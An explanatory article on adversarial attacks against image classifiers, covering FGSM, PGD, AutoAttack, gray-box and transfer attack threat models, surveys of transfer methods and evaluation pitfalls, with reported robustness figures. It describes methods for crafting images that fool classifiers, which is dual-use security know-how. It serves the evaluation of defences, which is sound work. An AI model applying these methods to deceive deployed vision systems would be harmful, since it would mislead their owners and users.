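# Gray-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers and training on noise as a defence

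## What is an adversarial image, and how is a classifier's resistance measured?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to a picture that makes the classifier mislabel it. Researchers sort such attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows part of the target, typically its architecture and training data, but cannot read its weights. The attacker therefore works out the change on a stand-in model and sends the altered picture to the real one. One candidate defence that takes little extra work is Gaussian augmentation, training the classifier on copies of its images with random noise added.

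Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the weakness in deep neural networks in 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a fast way to exploit it and proposed an explanation for it. Thousands of papers have followed, and most use the same few definitions, attacks and test sets.

### The classifier, its loss and the gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels square has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 3,072 values in all. Programmers usually rescale these values from the stored range of 0 to 255 to a range of 0 to 1. The classifier is a function with many adjustable weights, written θ. It turns the image x into one score for each possible label, z₁ to z_K, and outputs the label with the highest score. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that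 sum to one: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Training needs a single number for how wrong the output is when the correct label is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ, x, y) = −log p_y

The loss is close to zero when nearly all the probability is on the correct label, and about 4.6 when only 1% is. During training, a computer calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The same calculation can give the gradient with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓL. For the small image above, this is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses this list to change the image in a way that raises the loss. Computing the list directly requires the weights, which a gray-box attacker doesn't have.

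### A formal definition

Suppose the classifier labels x correctly as y. In the definition that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use, an image x′ is an adversarial example if the classifier gives it some label other than y, it lies within a distance ε of x, and its values are still valid pixel values. A change of label is an all-or-nothing event and hard to search for directly, so attacks solve a smoother problem in its place:

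maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The substitution is reasonable but inexact. With ten labels, a loss above log 10, or about 2.3, guarantees a mistake. The correct label then has less than a tenth of the probability, so some other label must have more. A loss below log 2, or about 0.69, guarantees a correct output. Between these two values, the output can be right or wrong.

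This kind of attack is untargeted, because any wrong label will do. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label (Suya, Suri and colleagues' 2023 survey, *SoK*), which is harder to achieve.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the size of δ. Under the L∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every colour value at once by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Under the L2 norm, the size is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 attacker can make small changes across the whole picture or larger changes to a few pixels.

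Researchers pick ε small enough that the true label should survive any permitted change, but this does not always hold at the most common setting, 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people images that a strong attack had altered by up to that amount to fool their own hardened network. They estimated that the original label no longer fitted roughly 10% of the attacked images. The study was small, but it suggests that the realistic ceiling for accuracy under attack at this setting is nearer 90% than 100%.

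### The test sets, and how the budgets compare

Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Krizhevsky, who created it, split it into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-100 has the same format but a hundred classes. ImageNet is much larger, and its images are closer to ordinary photography. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a classification task with 1,000 categories and more than a million photographs, gathered from Flickr and other search engines and labelled by hand. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), the paper behind a public leaderboard of the same name, set the budgets that most later work follows: L∞ 8/255 or L2 0.5 on the two CIFAR sets, and L∞ 4/255 on ImageNet.

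Attack papers tend to state budgets in L∞, while papers on noise state a standard deviation σ. To compare them one needs a common unit, and L2 length will serve. If every one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, the length of the change is

√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74

This is the longest change that an L∞ budget of 8/255 permits. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each value. The squared length of the noise averages 3072σ², so its length is about 55σ. With so many dimensions, the length varies little between draws (by about 0.7σ). Noise with σ = 0.25 therefore has a length of about 13.9 before any clipping to the valid pixel range. That is eight times the longest change the L∞ budget allows and nearly 28 times the L2 budget of 0.5.

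Length is a poor guide to harm, though. Along any one direction fixed in advance, the same noise typically moves the image by only about σ, or 0.25, because the rest of its length is spread over the other 3,071 directions. An attacker can put the whole budget into a direction that changes the classifier's output. Length also depends on image size. On a 224 by 224 pixel crop, a common input size for ImageNet, even the smaller budget of 4/255 allows an L2 length of about 6.1.

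### FGSM: one step along the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, to explain why tiny changes to an image can have a large effect. If the attacker shifts each of n values by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, and the weights have average size m, the score moves by εmn. The change in the score therefore grows with n, even though each value still shifts by only ε. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 96m. If the signs of the shifts are random and all the weights have the same size, the effects largely cancel and the score typically moves by about 1.7m. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the common designs behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

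The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, applies that trick to a network:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient once at the original image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and raises or lowers every colour value by the full ε accordingly. This would be the best possible L∞ attack if the loss were linear near x. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss for the desired label and steps in the opposite direction to reduce that loss.

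In the best-known example from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change of 0.007 per value, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixels, the same method raised one network's error rate to 87.15%, and the network assigned an average probability of 96.6% to the wrong labels.

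### PGD: many small steps

The loss of a deep network curves, so a gradient measured at the original image can point the wrong way a few brightness steps later. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, recomputes the gradient as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. One starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

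xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where α is a step size smaller than ε, and Π, the projection, moves the result back to the nearest permitted image. For an L∞ budget the projection is plain clipping. Take a colour value of 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, and for simplicity start from the original picture. Four steps upward bring it to 108. A fifth would make 110, which the projection cuts back to 108, while other values in the same picture may still be moving or may have turned round. Under an L2 budget the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the total change whenever it grows too long.

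Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were nearly equal. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

### AutoAttack: several attacks, worst case counted

That conjecture depends on PGD working properly on the network being tested, and sometimes it doesn't. Croce and Hein traced failures to the fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network puts almost all its probability on the correct label, the gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, even though adversarial examples may be close by. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, an improved PGD that used cross-entropy lowered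 accuracy only from 81.30% on unaltered images to 79.67%. The same procedure with a different loss lowered it to 41.16%. Researchers call this kind of defect gradient masking.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no tuning by the user:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, run on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same procedure on a loss built from ratios of differences between scores, which does not change if a defender multiplies all the scores by a constant;
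- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a mistake;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the classifier's output scores and no gradients.

The combined attack succeeds on an image if any of its four attacks finds an adversarial example. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models with deterministic defences and measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For one network that classifies handwritten digits, robustness fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

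### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share of images for which no permitted change causes a mistake. Croce and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is generally intractable, so in practice researchers measure the share that the classifier still labels correctly under a particular attack. This figure means little unless the attack and the budget are reported with it. It is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed where this one failed. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no adversarial example exists within some distance.

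The RobustBench leaderboard has examples of how loose the upper bound can be. AutoAttack puts the robust accuracy of MeanSparse, a CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the model's unusual design lowers this to 73.10%. Another entry adds a component to an existing hardened network. AutoAttack, with direct access to the full model, put its robust accuracy at 71.28%. The figure fell to 64.20% when the evaluators also tried adversarial examples made on the original network, which exposed weaknesses AutoAttack had missed.

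Attack success rate measures robustness from the attacker's side, but papers compute it in two ways. If every mislabelled image counts as a success, the rate is one minus the robust accuracy. Many evaluations instead consider only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. If a classifier has 90% clean accuracy and the attack makes it mislabel 40% of those correctly labelled images, its robust accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. The attack success rate is then 46% by the first method and 40% by the second.

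### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of training images, one runs an attack such as PGD against the network as it currently stands, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images with their correct labels. The next batch faces an attack on the updated network. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem in two layers:

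minimise over θ the average of ( maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

The attacker solves the inner maximization and the defender solves the outer minimization. A network's resistance depends heavily on how well the inner problem is solved during training. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at large budgets adapted to FGSM but had no resistance to PGD. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven PGD steps per batch at a budget of 8/255, kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same network with ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the now customary ten steps multiply the computation in each training iteration by nine.

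On RobustBench at L∞ 8/255, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The best entry, from Bartoldson and colleagues, reaches 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy using 300 million synthetic training images. Typical results are much lower. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) averaged the results of the 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard and looked up the same architectures' results with ordinary training. The last column below covers only the 90 models for which he had an ordinary-training result for exactly the same architecture.

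| Test set and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean change in clean accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 |

All these robust accuracies assume a white-box attacker, who has the network's weights and can compute its gradients directly.

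## What does a gray-box attacker know?

The owner of a deployed classifier rarely shares its weights, so researchers also test attackers who know less than the white-box attacker in the figures above. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the two ends of the range. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture, weights, training data and any defence. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it images and see its answers.

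A gray-box attacker knows more than a black-box attacker but less than a white-box one. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives several examples: an attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data, or might have data from the same distribution as the training set. These attackers differ greatly in strength. Someone with the weights but no training data can make adversarial images almost as well as a white-box attacker, because FGSM and PGD use only the weights, the image and its label. The missing data would matter more in a poisoning attack, which the taxonomy also covers, because poisoning plants bad examples in the training set.

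### Four pieces of knowledge

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, describe an attacker's knowledge with a tuple, (D, X, f, w). D is the training data and X the set of features the classifier uses. The learning algorithm is f, which includes the network's architecture and the loss it minimises in training, and w stands for the trained weights (θ in the formulas above). A hat marks something the attacker lacks and has to replace with a stand-in:

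- perfect knowledge, or white-box: (D, X, f, w)
- limited knowledge with surrogate data: (D̂, X, f, ŵ)
- limited knowledge with a surrogate learner: (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ)
- zero knowledge, or black-box: (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ)

In the typical limited-knowledge case, the attacker knows the architecture and collects images from a source similar to that of the target's training data. If the attacker can query the target, they may use its predictions as labels. The attacker then trains a classifier on these images and uses its weights ŵ in place of the target's.

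Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker with "zero knowledge" still knows something. Someone attacking an image classifier for animals, for example, knows that the features are pixels and that the classifier learned from pictures of animals. For images, the last two cases on the list are therefore nearly the same.

The gray-box attacker described at the outset, who has the architecture and the actual training data, is written (D, X, f, ŵ). This attacker knows more than Biggio and Roli's typical case allows, and lacks only the weights that a white-box attacker has. Retraining does not recover those weights exactly, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the images in random order.

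### Degrees of knowledge

Each item in the tuple is either known or replaced, but a real attacker's knowledge can be partial. The FAIL framework of Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (*Technical Report*, 2018), which Vassilev and colleagues cite for classifying gray-box attacks, has four adjustable dimensions: features, algorithms, instances and leverage. Instances are the training examples the attacker has, which may be only a fraction of the target's. Leverage is the part of the input that the attacker can alter. For example, a watermark that reveals tampering could stop the attacker from altering a region of an image undetected.

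The experiments used a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with 100 targeted attacks per setting. A white-box attacker succeeded 80% of the time. An attacker with 70% of the training images fooled the surrogate in 93% of attempts but the target in fewer than 20%. When the surrogate had one layer fewer than the target, the success rate on the target was about 10%. When the attacker could see only the central part of each image, the success rate on the target was below 10%, even though most attacks still worked on the surrogate. An attacker who cannot query the target could not detect this failure.

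These rates are low, partly because the attacks were targeted. Earlier work had found success rates above 80% with limited data. Suciu and colleagues attributed the difference to how the attacker in that work had extended the training set, which produced a surrogate closer to the target.

### Queries, feedback and data

Suya and colleagues sorted 164 published attacks on image classifiers by four properties:

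- query access: whether the attacker can try out images on the target before the final attempt;
- feedback: whether the target returns only a label, scores for its top few labels, or scores for all of them;
- data quality: whether the attacker's data overlaps completely, partly or not at all with the target's, judged by distribution and not by individual images;
- data quantity: whether there is enough data to train a useful model.

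Suya and colleagues treat public pretrained models separately. Someone who downloads a network trained on data like the target's benefits from that data without having it. Architecture is not one of the four properties, and they call all 164 attacks black-box, even those that assume ample data from the target's distribution. Vassilev and colleagues would call many of these attackers gray-box.

Sorting the attacks this way exposed large gaps. No attack in the survey assumed plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's, although this is probably the most common situation in practice, since anyone can gather somewhat similar pictures from the internet. Only one attack was designed for a target that returns its top few scores, as many commercial services do. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, to this setting and easily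 beat the existing method. An attack that used only the label still did better than both for most of the range they tested, so neither top-score method was making good use of the extra information.

Suya and colleagues also found unfair comparisons. The paper that introduced the query attack ODS-RGF compared it with the Square Attack, but ODS-RGF had four surrogate models and the Square Attack had none. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average and the Square Attack 2,317. Suya and colleagues gave both attacks the same surrogates. Their version of the Square Attack first tried adversarial examples made on the surrogates, and ran the Square Attack itself only on images for which those failed. It needed 117 queries and succeeded every time, while ODS-RGF succeeded 97.7% of the time.

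Papers usually compare transfer attacks after a fixed number of steps, often 10 for untargeted attacks, even though a step of one attack can take far longer than a step of another. When Suya and colleagues ran one fast attack for more steps, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it still finished sooner than a slower attack took to run 40 steps. They recommend running each attack until its success rate levels off and comparing attacks by running time. A defence may look strong against a ten-step transfer attack only because the attack was stopped too early.

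### One term, several attackers

*Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) describes three definitions of "gray-box", from Taran and colleagues, from Zheng and Hong, and from Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*. Definitions differ mainly over whether the attacker lacks the weights or lacks knowledge of the defence. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists two gray-box attackers, one that has the network but is unaware of the defence and one that knows of the defence but lacks the network. In *Keep It Real* (2025), the attacker can run images through the defence but cannot compute gradients through it.

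| Definition | Architecture | Weights | Training data | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli, typical case | known | unknown | similar data only | not specified |
| Taran and colleagues | known | unknown | known | unknown |
| Zheng and Hong | known | unknown | not specified | strategy known, parameters unknown |
| Guo and colleagues | known | known | not specified | unknown |
| *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, variant | unknown | unknown | not specified | known |
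| *Keep It Real* | known | known | not specified | usable, but without gradients |

Surveys differ on the definition of "gray-box". *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) uses Guo and colleagues' definition, while the main example in *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) is an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. The meaning of "white-box" also varies. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), a paper on poisoning attacks, uses it for an attacker who knows the architecture and the data distribution, which is gray-box in the NIST taxonomy. A robust accuracy labelled "gray-box" is therefore hard to interpret without a list of what the attacker had access to.

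The last column of the table needs careful reading when the defence is Gaussian augmentation, because noise training changes the classifier's weights without adding a separate component in front of it. An attacker who doesn't know about the noise training will train the surrogate on clean images, while one who does can add the same noise to those images.

### The experiment of Guo and colleagues

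Guo and colleagues were testing defences that transform each image before classification, so their attacker had the network but not the transformation. They used ImageNet and ResNet-50, a standard network that classified 76% of unaltered images correctly. One transformation, total variance minimisation, keeps a random half of the pixels and reconstructs the simplest image consistent with them. Another, image quilting, rebuilds the image from a database of a million small, clean patches. They also tried JPEG compression, coarser colour values, and averaging the network's predictions over 30 random crops.

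Of four attacks computed on the undefended network, three fooled it nearly every time and FGSM fooled it on 80–90% of images. Random crops raised accuracy on the attacked images to 40–60%, while total variance minimisation and quilting raised it to 30–40%.

Guo and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on quilted images and attacked it with adversarial examples made on the original network. This is close to a gray-box test in the (D, X, f, ŵ) sense, although they called it black-box, because the two networks shared an architecture and underlying photographs and differed in their weights. The retrained network's accuracy was 70% on unaltered images and 64–66% under the four attacks, at an average perturbation of 6% of the image's L2 length. At the same average perturbation, accuracy was 31–40% when the attacker had the retrained network's weights but still not the quilting step.

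These results are now mainly of historical interest. Guo and colleagues expected quilting and total variance minimisation to be hard to attack because both are random and difficult to differentiate. Athalye and colleagues soon showed that an attacker can overcome both obstacles by using a smooth approximation of the hard-to-differentiate step when computing the gradient, and by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Li and colleagues report that these techniques broke most existing defences that relied on obscuring gradients.

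### How realistic are the assumptions?

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work in industry on many kinds of AI system, not only image classifiers. Only 7.7% said their model was publicly available, and 6.6% said their training data was. The conditions for a white-box attack with altered inputs held for 4.1%, and those for a black-box attack held for 34.6%. The closest match to an attacker who has everything except the weights was a private model with public training data, open queries and visible outputs, which 2.6% reported.

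That last figure probably understates how much attackers can learn about the data. Among respondents who kept their training set private, about 17% had drawn more than half of it from public sources, so an attacker could collect much of the same material. But 47% of the respondents with private training sets had used no public data.

The assumption that the attacker knows the architecture is easier to justify. *AESOP* (2026), which presents an attack that overloads chains of models, argues that production systems mostly use well-known architectures. An attacker can often learn which one is in use from documentation, response times or fingerprinting (identifying a model from its behaviour). The assumption fails for custom designs. If no surrogate is similar enough, the attacker has to fall back on queries, which are slower and give a noisier signal.

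In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents took a model from a third party and fine-tuned it on their own data. If that model is public, an attacker can download the same starting weights and fine-tune a copy to use as a surrogate. This surrogate would probably be closer to the target than one trained from scratch, even though the target's final weights remain secret. Laboratory tests that train both networks from random starting weights do not cover this kind of attacker.

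The survey also gives a reason to study attacks that need no queries. Outsiders could send no queries in 36.5% of cases and fewer than 100 in another 15.6%. Most of the query attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of respondents reported. In a further 7.4% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but not see the outputs, which makes a transfer attack the natural choice.

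Real attackers may not go to this trouble. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied a commercial detector of phishing pages. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the study found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples for which the detector's output had been uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation.

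There is still a good case for testing defences against attackers who know more than today's attackers do. Weights can leak, and a defence that depends on secrecy may then fail all at once. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long history of defences that seemed to work against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones, including 13 that Tramèr and colleagues defeated with attacks tailored to each.

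### Three tests of transferable robustness

Claims that a noise-trained classifier has "transferable" robustness can refer to three separate tests, and a classifier may pass one and fail another.

Testing whether resistance to random noise carries over to adversarial images requires attacking the classifier. Measuring its accuracy on noisy images is not enough, because random noise is spread over thousands of directions, while an attacker concentrates the change in one.

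Resistance to adversarial examples from one surrogate may not extend to those from other surrogates. A noise-trained target may do well against a surrogate trained on clean images simply because the two networks differ. The test therefore has to vary the surrogate's architecture, data and training, including training with noise. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) formalises attacker scenarios of this kind.

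The hardest test of a defence against gray-box attacks is to give the attacker the weights. A white-box attacker can do everything a gray-box attacker can, including training a surrogate, so true robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall. Measured accuracy can still rise if gradient masking makes the white-box attack less effective, so a careful evaluator runs both attacks and counts the worse result for each image. The quilting network of Guo and colleagues lost roughly half of its accuracy on attacked images once the attacker had its weights.

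## How is an attack made without the target's gradients, and how much does partial knowledge help?

An attacker without the target's weights usually makes adversarial examples on their own surrogate model and applies them to the target, which is called a transfer attack. This often works because networks trained on similar images tend to have similar gradients.

### A transfer attack step by step

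*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) describes the procedure for an attacker who cannot query the target and does not know its training data or model type. An attacker who knows more follows the same steps, but with training data or a model type closer to the target's.

1. Obtain data. The attacker collects images D̂, ideally from the same distribution as the target's training set D. The gray-box attacker described earlier has D itself.
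2. Train a surrogate f̂ on these images, or download one that somebody else has trained.
3. Run a gradient attack such as PGD on the surrogate: maximise L(f̂(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
4. Save x + δ as an image file and submit it. The attack succeeds if the target f gives it a label other than y.

Step 3 is a white-box attack on the surrogate, so it nearly always works there. Step 4 is less certain to work. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines the strict form of the attack as one in which the attacker sends no queries to the target while making the image, and so gets no feedback.

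Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, looked for the best point to stop training a surrogate. For all but one of their attacks, this point was the same for every target, so an attacker could find it by testing on their own models, without querying the real target.

Saving an adversarial image to a file may also undo part of the change, through rounding or compression. A real attacker usually has to submit a PNG or JPEG file, but Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* that several studies score images held as floating-point numbers, which can take values between the 256 brightness levels.

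### Overfitting to the surrogate

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under shared settings. In most tests, they used ResNet-50 to make adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, with ten steps and an L∞ budget of 16/255. This budget is four times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet, so the attacks would succeed less often at that more usual setting.

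The undefended targets were three other convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, and four vision transformers, which cut it into patches and relate the patches to each other. Wang and colleagues' averages also include ResNet-50 itself and five defended models. The table below shows the two undefended groups separately.

| Attack | Main idea | ResNet-50 | Other convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
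|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one step | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| I-FGSM | ten plain steps | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| MI-FGSM | momentum | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| VMI-FGSM | momentum and nearby gradients | 99.6% | 65.0% | 46.7% |
| MEF | flat regions of high loss | 99.3% | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| DIM | random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 64.8% | 40.5% |
| OPS | many random transformations | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% |
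| BFA | feature-level loss | 98.4% | 90.4% | 73.5% |
| DRA | refined surrogate | 94.3% | 96.5% | 82.0% |

I-FGSM is PGD without the random starting point. It fools the surrogate twice as often as FGSM does but fools the other networks less often. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the extra steps exploit details of the surrogate's loss that other networks don't share. The improvements below are all meant to stop the attack from relying on such details.

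### What each improvement corrects

Wang and colleagues sort the attacks into six categories according to whether they change the gradient calculation, the input, the loss, the surrogate, the number of surrogates, or how the perturbation is produced.

Gradient-based attacks make the direction of the steps more stable. MI-FGSM keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along its sign:

gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

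xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ⁺¹) )

The factor μ, often 0.9, sets how quickly old gradients fade. Suppose the scaled gradient for one colour value is 3, then −1, then 3. Plain steps would go up, down and up. With μ at 0.9, the running total is 3, then 1.7, then 4.53, so MI-FGSM goes up each time. VMI-FGSM also uses gradients from points around the current image. MEF looks for a region where the loss is high even at its lowest point, so that a target with a slightly different loss is still likely to misclassify the image.

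Input transformations make an attack less dependent on the exact position and scale of the image. DIM randomly resizes the image and pads it back to its original size before computing each gradient. Later methods rotate blocks of the image, mix in other images or combine several transformations. OPS adds random perturbations to a range of transformations and has the highest success rates in the table against models other than the surrogate.

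A feature-level attack tries to change the activations in one of the surrogate's intermediate layers, rather than relying on the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the final output. Wang and colleagues argue that different networks are more likely to share the features captured in intermediate layers. The Intermediate Level Attack, or ILA, takes a finished adversarial example and pushes its features further in the same direction. In Miller and Vosoughi's CIFAR-10 tests, I-FGSM examples from one ResNet-18 reduced a separately trained ResNet-18 to 22.4% accuracy, and adding ILA reduced it to 10.0%. BFA weights the features, suppressing those specific to the surrogate and strengthening those likely to matter to other models.

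Other attacks change the surrogate itself, either by altering only how gradients flow back through it or by retraining it. DRA, introduced in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022), fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradient matches the direction in which a picture becomes more typical of its class. Moving against that gradient should take the picture away from real examples of the class, which any accurate classifier has to recognise. The gain is large even when the surrogate and target have the same architecture. Against a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each picture, PGD with a ResNet-50 surrogate succeeded 39.6% of the time without DRA and 98.3% with it.

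Miller and Vosoughi found that another refinement, stopping the surrogate's training early, takes much less computation. They saved their CIFAR-10 surrogates throughout 90 passes over the data, and those from roughly passes 20 to 40 worked best. At a budget of 0.05, about 13/255, MI-FGSM examples from a fully trained ResNet-18 reduced a separate ResNet-18 to 15.6% accuracy. Examples from the undertrained version, itself a less accurate classifier, reduced it to 2.2%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. The effect disappeared when both models were adversarially trained.

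An ensemble attack raises the average loss of several surrogates, so the result depends less on the quirks of any one model. Wang and colleagues used four convolutional networks as surrogates, with MI-FGSM as the underlying attack. The basic ensemble fooled the four transformers 54.4% of the time on average, compared with 22.8% for ResNet-50 alone. MBA, which samples many variants of a surrogate's weights, reached 71.0%.

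Generation-based attacks, the remaining category, train a separate network to produce the perturbation. Once trained, the network needs no gradient search for each new picture. The best of these attacks in the review, LTP, fooled the transformers 78.9% of the time.

### Unfair comparisons

Wang and colleagues found that several newer gradient-based attacks did worse than VMI-FGSM under the same settings, so published gains are not always real improvements. On the seven undefended models other than the surrogate, the average success rate was 31.5% for AI-FGTM, 37.7% for AdaMSI-FGM and 54.6% for VMI-FGSM. Some papers introducing new attacks had left strong earlier methods out of their comparisons. Others had compared an input transformation only with gradient-based attacks, even though an attacker can use both together.

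Two papers that both report success against "ResNet-50" may have tested targets of different strength. Torchvision, a widely used software library, now supplies ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, and these resist attacks better than the old ones. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer weights.

They also ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use, because many of the most successful attacks compute gradients on several altered copies of the image at every step. This further supports Suya and colleagues' argument for comparing attacks by running time.

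### When random resizing hurts

Many later attacks include random resizing by default, on the assumption that more varied inputs improve transfer. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) tested this assumption by keeping the attack fixed and changing the surrogate. They ran MI-FGSM on ImageNet at 16/255, with and without resizing, against four targets with different architectures.

Resizing raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% with an ordinary ResNet-50 as surrogate, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose success rate fell on all four targets. The adversarially trained surrogate still did better, but resizing cut its lead over the ordinary surrogate's best result from 17.4 percentage points to 7.1.

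Jiang and Chen then compared ResNet-50 surrogates that differed only in their adversarial training budget. Against the transformer Swin-B, resizing added 13.0 points with the ordinary surrogate, but subtracted 5.5 points at a training budget of 0.5/255, 12.5 points at 2/255 and 6.6 points at 8/255. Against another transformer, resizing was clearly harmful only at budgets of 2/255 and above.

Jiang and Chen propose an explanation based on how steady the gradient is around an image. They compared the gradient at an image with gradients at points up to 1/255 away, and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.64 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.98 for an adversarially trained one. Resizing shifts the gradient of both networks. For the ordinary network, averaging over resized copies also removes noise, which more than makes up for the shift, but the adversarially trained network has little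 noise to remove. They present this only as a possible mechanism.

The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10, at a few points in each direction, and did not hold on CIFAR-100. The tests covered only surrogates with L∞ adversarial training, so the result may not extend to surrogates trained on random noise. Still, an evaluator who uses an adversarially trained surrogate and leaves resizing on can overestimate the target's robustness.

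### The eight DUMB scenarios

The DUMB framework, from *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, varies what the attacker knows about the target. Its name comes from dataset sources, model architecture and balance (the proportion of training images in each class). The surrogate and target can match or differ on each of the three, which gives eight cases.

| Case | Dataset source | Architecture | Class balance | Success in the original tests |
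|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | same | same | same | higher (white-box) |
| C2 | same | same | different | higher |
| C3 | same | different | same | much lower |
| C4 | same | different | different | much lower |
| C5 | different | same | same | higher |
| C6 | different | same | different | higher |
| C7 | different | different | same | much lower |
| C8 | different | different | different | much lower |

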